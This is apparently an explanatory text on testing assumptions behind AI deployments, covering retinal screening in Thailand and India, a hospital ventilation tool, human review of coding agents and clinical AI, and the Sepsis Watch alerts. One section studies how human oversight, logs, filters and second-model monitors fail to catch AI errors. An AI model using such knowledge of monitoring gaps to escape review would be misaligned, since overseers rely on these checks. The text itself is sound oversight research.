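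On their early visits, the researchers learned how screening already worked. Nurses usually emailed normal-looking photos to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and got an answer one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photos by instant message and usually heard back within days. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but not to judge its severity. One told the researchers, "I don't know what to call it." The specialists mostly worked elsewhere, so the team already had reason to expect that a patient who needed to see one would have to travel.

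The system's rejection rate became clear only in use, when it rejected more than a fifth of the photos. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, set it to reject photos below a certain quality. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected photos.

The lighting was presumably no better before the software arrived. An interviewer could have asked, "Where do you take the photos, and how many come out dark or blurred?" Google could then have checked the answer against archived photos from the national screening programme's cameras. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* used archived images from 2015 and 2017, which specialists sorted into gradable and ungradable. A few hundred photos like these would have given a rough rejection rate before any patient was affected.

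Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if the developers had understood their work before deployment. This is plausible for the lighting, but Google had built its first model by 2016, so interviews held shortly before the clinics started using the system could have changed the procedure around the model but not the original choice of training photos. The researchers discovered the problem during a supervised trial, after it had inconvenienced some patients but before wider use.

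A test in India, rather than interviews, revealed a similar problem. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a commercial model whose developers had used hospital photos of patients with dilated pupils. In the test, field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras and didn't dilate pupils. The model found only about 63% of the cases that needed referral, and about 70% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. Any of the field workers could have quickly described how the photos differed, but measuring how much the difference mattered took a test on 20,489 eyes.

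### What "ungradable" means

The Thai system labelled a rejected photo "ungradable". The developers took this to mean that a blur or dark area might hide something the model needed for a definite result. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that clinicians differ over which photos are gradable, depending on their equipment and experience, and a nurse could see a healthy eye in a photo the system had rejected.

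Under the trial's procedure, clinics told patients whose photos were "ungradable" to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought the journey was unnecessary. In response, the researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist reviewed the rejected photo and the patient's records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. The interviews and observation exposed the misunderstanding too late for the first patients but early enough to spare later ones unnecessary trips.

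Later evidence lends some support to the nurses' view. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,537 photos of patients whom Google's system had screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system labelled 20.9% of the photos ungradable for retinopathy, while US eye specialists rejected 13.1% of the same photos. The study included only photos on which all three specialists agreed, so the difference might not be the same for less clear-cut photos.

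The system rejected about a third of the photos from patients over 60, compared with 15% from younger patients. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers deliberately set a strict threshold so that the part of the model that looks for disease would get better photos. A hospital could in principle choose a lower threshold, but to choose well, it would have to ask its staff and patients how a rejected photo affects them.

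### Time, sockets and internet connections

Google's system sent each photo over the internet for processing, and several of the Thai clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients". The clinics had these connections before the trial, so asking "How long does it take you to send a photo?" might have revealed the problem then, but it came out during the trial instead. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) later reported that slow internet and technical trouble with cameras still had no validated solutions.

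The new procedure for rejected photos also assumed that specialists had time to review them. If Thailand screened 60% of its 4.5 million patients and the system rejected a fifth of their photos, specialists would have 540,000 cases to review each year. With 200 specialists, that is 2,700 each, or about 11 per working day. This is far less work than reading everyone's photos, but it is still a lot, given that the system was bought because specialists are scarce. Someone should ask the specialists whether they can take on these reviews before assuming they can.

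In a hospital study, *Anticipated Barriers and Facilitators to the Implementation of an AI Tool*, Barrado-Martín, Mathur and colleagues (2026) asked about time and equipment before anyone had used the tool. The tool, AISaT, is software from University College London that is meant to reduce the spread of airborne infections. A user describes a room, including its dimensions, its airflow and the number of people in it. The software then simulates the air and recommends where to put equipment such as portable air filters or screens.

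The researchers first held informal talks and meetings with 70 people: 12 patients and members of the public, 31 national figures in ventilation and 27 hospital staff. These helped them decide whom to recruit and what to ask. They then shadowed four staff members for eight hours in total and interviewed 18 others for about 34 minutes each. The participants worked in clinical care, infection control, building maintenance and management at two UK teaching hospitals.

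Many of the barriers they described were physical. Wards had little free floor space and few sockets, and portable filters added noise and heat. Some older buildings couldn't support more electrical equipment, and nearby building work had left some staff with sealed windows. One clinician warned that an agitated patient could push a filter over and hurt somebody. A simulation of the air could easily miss this hazard, since the best place for cleaning the air might be within the patient's reach. AISaT's developers rely on the user to avoid putting filters in dangerous positions.

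A manager said that staff desperate for space sometimes change a room's use without going through the official safety process. AISaT's advice depends on who is in the room, so someone has to run AISaT again after such a change. If nobody tells the person responsible for it, the filter may stay where it suited the old use. The developers could ask, "When did this room last change its use, and who found out?"

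Staff also disagreed about who would be responsible for the tool. Some expected a committee to decide, while one thought the hospital would impose it. A clinician asked to imagine filters on the ward objected that checking them was "not our job". During the shadowing, the researchers heard that adding or moving filters could mean closing an area, and that medical and infection-control teams refuse such closures nine times out of ten, at least until they have negotiated. Other worries included workload, the cost of the filters and their maintenance.

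Staff knew about the sockets and sealed windows from experience, and some had already worked with portable filters, but they were guessing how colleagues would react to AISaT, so that evidence is weaker. No clinical trial has yet shown which barriers matter. Still, staff raised these problems in the interviews before the tool could harm anyone, and Barrado-Martín and colleagues report that the findings influenced its further development.

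### Does anybody need the tool?

Some of the hospital staff couldn't see what AISaT was for. An infection-control specialist said that operating theatres depend on central ventilation, and added, "I'm not sure where we can use them." One clinician wanted more isolation rooms and more frequent air changes, but not more technology. Others thought the tool could reassure staff during a pandemic, and a manager suggested using it to check designs for new rooms.

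Organisational staff were generally optimistic, while clinical and infection-control staff were more sceptical or cautious. A developer who spoke only to managers could have concluded that hospital staff wanted AISaT on the wards. Staff found it more acceptable in places such as outpatient areas and isolation rooms, which could help a developer choose where to try it. Indifference may be more common than it appeared in the interviews, because 22 of the 56 people the researchers first approached at one hospital never replied, and people who don't care about ventilation were probably less likely to answer.

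Developers have long built tools that clinicians don't need. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) cites a 1993 paper by Heathfield and Wyatt, which found that clinical decision-support programs were failing to meet clinicians' real needs. Involving clinicians in the design can help, but a program that suits one group may still fail with another. Physicians have since complained that sepsis alerts told them nothing new. In these cases, as with the document-tagging tool that nobody had asked for, the false belief came to light after the product was built.

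One reason may be that developers start with the technology. In *From code to clinic*, an interview published by the optics society SPIE, a developer of medical AI admits to getting excited about new technology and then looking for "a problem I can apply it to".

The ministry wanted Google's system for its speed, but Beede and colleagues report that the Thai nurses foresaw two other benefits. The nurses hoped to become better at reading the photos themselves, and they wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their opinions. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. If Google had sent the results straight to the specialists, the system might have been just as fast, but the nurses would have got neither benefit. The researchers learned this by asking what nurses wanted from the system, not just whether they wanted it.

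### When an accurate model isn't enough

Google's model remained accurate in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand, where it identified sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. Yuan and Lee note that it found 91.4% of these cases, compared with 84.8% for local specialists, and gave about as many false alarms. But they add that accuracy alone doesn't improve anyone's health. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients because of disease, ungradable photos or poor sight, and the local health system needs the means to see and treat such patients.

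A high accuracy figure can also mislead people about how far to trust a single result. In the Indian study, counting only gradable photos, the model detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. About 37 in every 1,000 patients with gradable photos had severe disease. The model would find 36 of them but would also wrongly label about 35 of the other 963 as severe, so a "severe" result is right only about half the time.

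This may be perfectly good for deciding who should see a specialist. The model underestimated four of the severe cases in the sample, but it still rated them as moderate, which was enough for a referral. If a nurse wants to prove a diagnosis to a sceptical doctor, the same result is much weaker evidence than one would expect from "97%". The developers can't tell which of these uses matters in a clinic without asking the people who work there.

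The accuracy figures also exclude photos the system rejected as ungradable. In the Indian sample, it rejected 947 photos and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674 others. Each rejected photo led to a referral, so a specialist clinic that planned its staffing from the accuracy figures could be badly short of appointments.

None of this makes the system a failure. Google Research reports more than a million screenings with its partners across India, Thailand and Australia. The Indian figures came from checking photos after deployment, not from interviews. Interviews could have helped earlier by establishing how many false alarms and rejected photos the clinics could handle.

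### Comparing the performance needed with the performance available

Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, propose checking before anyone builds a model whether it can realistically perform well enough to be useful and avoid harm. If it can't, there is a mismatch. For example, a speech-recognition program that makes some mistakes is good enough for voicemail, because people can usually work out what the caller meant, but not for a court transcript, where the exact words matter.

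The method builds on an earlier grid whose two dimensions are how much expertise a task requires and how well a model must perform before people find it valuable. Counting steps, for example, takes far less expertise than recognising cancer in a tissue sample. To find out what else makes a mismatch likely, Saxena and colleagues collected 774 examples of AI, made up of 261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. They left out deliberate misuse, such as identity theft, because they were interested in systems that caused harm when people used them as intended.

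Five researchers rated the examples on the grid and labelled the likely causes of failure, such as poor data. Over a year of weekly discussions, they turned the causes into seven matrices, each showing how factors combine to make an idea more or less risky. A team places its idea on the matrices, then looks for changes that would move it to a safer area.

Developers can estimate how well a model will perform under good conditions, but much of the other information has to come from users and the people the system affects. The table applies this comparison to the Thai clinics. Which role supplies which information is an inference from the method.

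| What the team needs to know | Who can supply it | What the Thai study showed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on good photos | Developers | More than 90% |
| Quality of photos on a busy day | Nurses, with a test to confirm it | Poor lighting, and more than a fifth of photos rejected |
| Cost of a missing result | Nurses and patients | At first, a trip to another clinic |
| Whether someone would notice a wrong result | Nurses and specialists | Most nurses felt able to spot disease, but not to judge its severity |
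| What makes a result worth having | Nurses, patients and managers | Nurses wanted to learn and to have evidence for doctors |

Only nurses and patients could say what problems a missing result would cause them or what would make the system worth using. But a developer could measure the quality of the photos without interviewing anyone, if somebody thought to collect ordinary photos from the clinics.

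The evidence for the method is still thin. The researchers tried it on six case studies themselves. They got feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, but don't mention any from front-line staff. Mismatches are also easier to find in a system that has already failed than in a new idea. Nobody has yet shown that teams who use the matrices abandon or improve more bad projects than teams who don't.

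The performance a task needs can also change. When the Thai researchers asked specialists to review rejected photos, they reduced the burden of each rejection on patients without changing the model. A team that finds its model doesn't perform well enough for a task can therefore try to improve the model, change the work around it, or choose an easier task. The people who do the work are well placed to say which changes are realistic.

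## Which beliefs about safeguards turn out to be false?

Organisations often deploy a model they know makes mistakes because they expect something else to catch the mistakes. Usually this is a person who checks the output, but it may also be another team that has dealt with the risk, the vendor's safety tests, a log, a filter, or staff who can do the job by hand when the software fails. Research on reviewers suggests that the earlier sepsis calculation was optimistic in assuming that nurses recognise every true alert they have time to open.

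### How developers check the work of software agents

A *software agent* is an AI program that plans and carries out programming tasks itself, for example by editing files and running commands. Companies that use these agents generally rely on a developer to supervise them. Developers ought to be good at this, since they understand the technology and can run the code to test it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for work at least once a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. Each developer explained what oversight meant to them and what they did before, during and after the agent's work. The interviewer didn't give them a definition of oversight.

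Before the agent started work, developers exercised *a priori control* by changing its settings or writing standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. In *co-planning*, developer and agent worked out a plan together and split the job into small pieces. Developers also watched the agent as it worked and stopped it if it went wrong (*real-time monitoring*), and checked the finished code (*post hoc review*).

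The developers interviewed rarely monitored their agents in real time, though a manager who writes "a developer supervises the agent" may assume they do. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Someone who gives an agent a whole day's work can't rely on the result being easy to check.

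Developers varied a lot in how they checked the code afterwards. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Many used shortcuts, each of which depends on an assumption. The questions in the table are suggestions that did not come from the researchers.

| Shortcut | What the developer takes for granted | A question that tests it |
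|---|---|---|
| Reading the agent's plan instead of its code | The agent followed the plan. | "When did you last compare the two, and what differed?" |
| Accepting code that passes its tests | The tests cover everything that matters. | "Who wrote the tests, and what don't they cover?" |
| Skimming the code or the agent's summary | A serious mistake would stand out. | "Which mistake did you find only later?" |
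| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar material | The agent is right where the developer can't judge. | "Which part of this could you not have written yourself?" |

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Their manager could truthfully record that a human had reviewed all the code. An interviewer should also ask what kind of mistake the reviewer would have recognised.

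Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy when agents produce more than anyone can read closely. They interviewed heavy users, mostly at well-resourced firms, and expect other people to find oversight harder. They did not measure how many mistakes got past the reviewers.

### Confident reviewers who missed the mistake

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people fix silent defects in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but still passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

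Most of those who missed a defect had done some checking. Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so a manager who asked "Did you check it?" could have got an honest "yes" nearly every time. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and in 35 they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

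In one task, a program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would probably not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A good question to ask a reviewer is therefore, "What did you try, and what would you have seen if the agent had got it wrong?"

Asking reviewers how confident they are is much less useful. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. An interviewer could ask a reviewer which of yesterday's checks was the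 most careful and which was the most hurried, then have someone else re-examine the hurried one.

Participants also did better just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the difference may not be real. If it is, safeguards that rely on people checking a model that is usually right are likely to miss many defects.

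The researchers planted the defects in short tasks, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% isn't a general rate for human review. More skilled programmers did better, but people who often delegated work to agents did not. A manager therefore can't safely assume that someone who uses an agent every day is good at checking its work.

### Do doctors catch wrong advice?

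Hospitals that use AI for diagnosis usually point out that a doctor makes the final decision. Researchers have doubted this safeguard for years. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites *Do as AI Say*, a 2021 study led by Gaube, as part of the evidence that people overseeing AI can fail to notice bad output.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another early experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

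Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation with radiology residents, found a stronger effect of training. Residents at the higher training level had about 90% lower odds of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. But the residents read written scenarios rather than images.

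The best-known recent trials instead test whether doctors do better with AI than without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them, all randomised. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning when doctors could use GPT-4. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

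However, doctors using AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone in either of the later trials. They should have beaten it if they were catching its errors and keeping its correct answers. So better average results don't show that a hospital's doctors are an effective check on the model.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked at both issues, though not in a randomised trial. Forty-six dermatology doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer and sources given by an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

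In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Answers with supporting sources are usually right, which makes the exceptions dangerous. CORA was right on 93% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources found at least one that supported the answer, compared with 66% otherwise. The study's doctors had an advantage over busy clinicians because they had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's and then rate every source. An interviewer can ask doctors, "Do you make up your mind before you look at the AI's answer?" and "What did the last source you opened say?"

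*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines an AI adviser used in African primary care clinics. Evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%) of its responses and considered 37 of them major safety concerns. They judged that clinicians had followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Clinicians did not act on the other 48, so their review completely stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations.

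Review appears to have gone much better in a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI. The pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 477 of these readings, and their accuracy got worse in 32. In 12 of those 32, or 0.2% of all readings with AI, they had adopted an error made by the AI.

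That result is encouraging, but the 0.2% doesn't measure the share of the AI's errors that got past the pathologists. Giving way 12 times would be excellent if the AI had wrongly contradicted them 600 times, but if it had done so only 24 times, they would have given way half the time. A hospital that sees a figure like this in a sales presentation should ask how often the AI was wrong.

Adding explanations may not stop biased advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check. An interviewer could ask, "If you doubted this result, how would you check it, and how long would that take?"

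Reviewers also need to know what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) asked people from psychology and computer science to check an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted to understand their role and responsibilities more clearly. A hospital can ask its own reviewers, "What are you supposed to look for, and how long do you get for each case?"

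Interviews can't establish how many errors reviewers miss, because the reviewers don't know about them. A hospital could measure its own staff's miss rate by mixing cases with known errors into a practice session, although people may check more carefully when they know they are practising.

### Risks that another team was supposed to handle

People may also fail to address a risk because they think it is somebody else's responsibility. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the agents they were building for users. All had dealt with the risks of such products, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most developers.

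Fifteen of the 35 described taking only limited responsibility for some risks, either because another team had built the component or because the risk seemed to be outside their job. One developer, a self-described "tech guy", would make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible but considered the rest the organisation's responsibility, and said regulation was "not really my concern". Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness. The team that owned the tool did not prioritise fixing it, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

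The developers also disagreed about whether to blame users when the agent fails. One saw the agent as just a tool and thought that if it didn't work well, "the office worker is to blame". Another thought it would be wrong to fire an employee for something the agent did. If the office worker assumes that IBM has already made the agent safe, the worker and the first developer are each relying on the other to prevent problems.

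These interviews don't prove that nobody was handling the risks. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools, and Lee and colleagues did not directly assess how well these covered agents. To find out, an interviewer would have to follow up with the people the developers named. The interviewer could start by asking a developer, "Which risks of this product does somebody else look after, and when did you last speak to them about it?" The interviewer then asks that person the same question, and if each names the other, the safeguard doesn't exist.

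Lee and colleagues also used a diagram called a *bow-tie analysis*. The interviewee writes a risk in the middle of the page, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Controls that should prevent the risk go between it and its causes, and controls that should limit the damage go between it and its consequences. Other interviewers could use the same diagram and ask the interviewee to write beside each control who runs it and the date somebody last saw it work.

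In the invented hospital, the risk might be "the alerts stop and nobody notices". On their diagrams, the ward manager writes "IT monitors the server" and the IT department writes "the ward will ring us". Each diagram looks complete on its own, so people can see the gap only when they compare the two.

### Safety tests on a different version of the model

A hospital that buys a chatbot built on another company's model will probably rely on that company's safety tests, assuming they covered the same system its patients will use. But besides the model, that system includes written instructions to the model, moderation filters, hosting arrangements and rules for routing requests, and the provider may update any of these.

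*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether customers can connect a published safety test to the system they are using. They would need to know exactly which version the company tested, see which version is answering them, and have a clear account of which changes lead to new tests or limit what the old ones show. The researchers reviewed the public documents of seven model developers and six hosting providers, and none of the 13 met all these requirements.

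Companies do test their models. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. But the model name a customer uses may not always refer to the same version. Google, for example, offers an "auto-updated alias" for its Gemini models, a name that switches to each new stable version when it comes out. A hospital using this alias could change models overnight without anyone there deciding to.

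The ICML paper also reports four small tests of deployed systems, which showed that behaviour could vary between hosts of the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages within a single deployment, and over time. The researchers couldn't tell what caused the differences, because no public information linked the systems to a specific tested version. A hospital whose patients write in several languages should be wary of relying on tests in English.

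Both reviews cover only public documents. Providers may keep better records internally, and a large customer might be able to get them through its contract. But the staff who use a model may know less about it than a reader of the public documents would. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had asked another team to set up an agent, and assumed that team had chosen the model.

An interviewer can ask the person who connected the chatbot to the hospital's systems, "Which version answered patients yesterday, and how do you know?" If the person gives only a product name, the interviewer should ask who would find out about an update, and then what the hospital would retest before letting patients use the new version.

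### Logs, filters and second models

A log can reveal a problem only if somebody reads it. An IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that clients in regulated fields needed a record of "each and every step" an agent took. Such a record is useful after an accident, but the developers in the Microsoft study seldom looked at action logs while the agent was working, and only skimmed them when they did.

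Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring works only if the right information is available and people both notice it and interpret it correctly. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, one possible fault is that a scan never reaches the software. If the radiologist's screen then shows no warning, it may look the same as it does for a healthy patient, so the fault could easily go unnoticed. The interviewer can ask, "How would you know if a scan hadn't gone through?"

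The interviewer checks whether a log is a working safeguard by asking who opened it last week, what they were looking for and what they did about what they found. If the system records who opens the log, the hospital can check the first answer in a few minutes.

A filter may let something harmful through or block something people need. One IBM developer's agent served bank customers, who sometimes had to see details that a filter might treat as sensitive, such as a transaction ID. The interviewer should therefore ask how many of a hundred harmful outputs the filter catches, and how many of a hundred harmless ones it blocks.

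Some teams won't know their filter's error rates. Ten of the IBM developers had trouble assessing risks, and one reason was a lack of examples with known right answers, which a team needs to calculate those rates. The person who chose the filter may know only what the supplier measured on its own examples.

Many teams use a second AI model to check the first. Lee and colleagues found that 17 of the 35 developers worried about inconsistent controls. Many of the controls used the same kind of AI as the product, so they could be unreliable in similar ways. One developer called this "introducing another point of failure". Another had built a checking agent that couldn't always tell whether an explanation was relevant to the recommended steps.

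One developer in the Microsoft study gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. That is reasonable if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If two models each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of errors (0.10 × 0.10). But if they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through and the second model adds nothing. The interviewer should therefore ask, "What has the second model caught that the first one missed?"

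### Who can do the job when the system is off?

The last resort is for people to take over from the AI system. Organisations tend to assume that staff who did the work before the software could do it again, and that newer staff could learn it quickly. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. Their sources include a case study of automated knowledge work and an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

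Programmers describe something similar. One developer in the Microsoft study wanted to make a very small change, something like the font size, to code an agent had written, and spent quite a while trying to understand the code first. A graduate student told Dissanayake and colleagues that their programming skills were "getting rusty". These are individual accounts, so they don't show how much skill people lose or how soon.

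Taking over can also be impossible for technical reasons. Some of the IBM developers had built in backups or made the agent's actions reversible, but others found that they couldn't prepare a backup for every tool or that some actions couldn't be undone. An interviewer should ask which actions are permanent, because a person who takes over after one of them can only limit the damage.

Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. They also switch to different procedures when they use it, because controllers are harder to supervise then.

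In a hospital, the interviewer can ask, "When did the system last go down, who noticed, and what did you do in the first ten minutes?" If it has never gone down, the interviewer can ask who on tonight's rota has done the job without it. The hospital could also rehearse a shift with the software off and extra staff standing by. That would be a better test of the fallback than anyone's prediction.

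### Turning an oversight template into questions

The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* covers many of these points on one form. It came out of a 2025 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science research. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using AI for a particular task. Under this definition, oversight requires assigning the job to people who can monitor the system and step in, so having a qualified person nearby isn't enough.

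The template describes the *task layer* (the work and the AI that supports it) separately from the *oversight layer* (the people and tools that monitor that work). It describes each layer under four headings: the task, the technology, the people and the organisation. Another part covers how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene.

Organisations can fill in the oversight parts up to three times, once for each level of oversight. *Real-time oversight* deals with individual cases, such as a radiologist correcting one report. *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases, such as a gradual fall in accuracy. *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A safeguard may work at one level and be missing at another. A radiologist who corrects the same error every night protects each patient, but nobody will fix the software unless someone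 who can fix it learns about the pattern.

The table uses the group's head-scan example. The entries in the middle column condense theirs, and the questions are an adaptation for interviews.

| Field in the template | Entry for the head-scan software | Interview question |
|---|---|---|
| AI system: ways it can fail | Poor images, unusual cases, scans that never arrive | "Which kind of scan do you not trust it with?" |
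| Oversight task: goals | Spot wrong or misleading output in each case | "What would a wrong result look like on your screen?" |
| Oversight technology | Highlighted areas and confidence scores | "When did a highlight last send you to the wrong place?" |
| Oversight personnel: authority | Radiologists can override the software | "When did you last overrule it, and did anyone ask you to justify that?" |
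| Oversight organisation: constraints | Time pressure, interruptions, high workload | "How many scans did you report last night, and who interrupted you?" |
| Monitor | Radiologists check for missed findings and false alarms | "Which results did you accept last night without a second look?" |
| Assess risk | A safety officer reviews emerging patterns | "Which pattern did you last report, and what came of it?" |
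| Decide | A committee can limit the software to certain patients | "What would make the committee do that, and who would tell it?" |
| Intervene | The clinical lead suspends the software and tells the supplier | "Who can switch it off at three in the morning?" |

The same form lists continuous monitoring of every case as the radiologist's responsibility, and lists time pressure, interruptions and high workload as constraints. The form may accurately describe both the plan and the department, but interviewers would have to ask the radiologist whether the monitoring is possible under those conditions.

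Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. When they wrote down the roles in the hiring example, they found that each of two official overseers might leave a problem to the other. The IBM interviews suggest the same kind of gap, and the group found it without waiting for a bad decision. But group members with relevant expertise completed the examples, so the examples don't show how the template works for an ordinary hospital or company. The group also acknowledges that thorough answers need the people who work directly with the AI.

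A form that a project manager fills in alone will describe the work as the manager imagines it. The hospital could have the manager fill in one copy alone, then a second from interviews with the reviewers, including someone who works nights. Each difference between the copies goes into the assumption register. If the manager names someone who can suspend the software at night, but the night radiologist has never heard of that person, the hospital should treat the safeguard as missing until it fixes the problem.

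## Why did a sepsis warning system depend on nurses?

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses had to catch an AI model's mistakes and also get doctors to take its correct warnings seriously. The hospital switched on the system, called Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department on 5 November 2018. Researchers interviewed and watched staff before and after that date, so the case shows which problems people foresaw and which they discovered only once the system was in use.

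Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often develops within hours. No single test confirms it, and even experts disagree about who has it. Treatment is more routine. Hospitals follow a *bundle*, a fixed set of steps that includes antibiotics, blood cultures to look for an infection, and a test for lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood of very ill patients. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that in the months before the warning system launched, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department got all three within three hours.

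*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes the automatic alerts the hospital had already tried. A pop-up in the patient record appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Duke's clinicians also thought most treatment failures came from poor follow-up, not from missing the sepsis. The developers therefore sent the new alerts to a nurse, who would screen them, phone the doctor and keep track of the treatment.

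### The score, the cards and the phone call

Every hour, the model estimates how likely each adult patient is to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. Its inputs include age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. A separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the criteria.

A tablet app shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria, red means high risk (a score above 60%), orange means medium risk and yellow means low risk. The tablet is used by a *rapid response nurse*, who has critical-care experience and helps with patients who are getting worse anywhere in the hospital. This nurse monitors the emergency department remotely and doesn't see the patients in person.

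When a red or black card appears, the nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient's care. The physician decides whether to treat for sepsis, because the nurse has no authority to diagnose it. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list, checks over the next few hours that staff complete the bundle, and follows up on anything missing.

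On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and about seven more were at high risk. At the red threshold, 20% of the model's alerts were correct (its *positive predictive value*). A nurse phoning a busy senior doctor about a red card could therefore expect the model to be wrong about four times in five.

### Two views of the same alerts

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sahil Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. They recruited participants between January and April 2019 and began interviewing four months after launch, so that staff had time to form a view. In interviews averaging 35 minutes, they asked each person what helped and what got in the way at every step of the procedure.

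The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. They thought it was more accurate than the hospital's older warning score and found the app easy to use. Physicians complained of false alarms, some for patients with lung disease, and of missed cases. One physician had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them.

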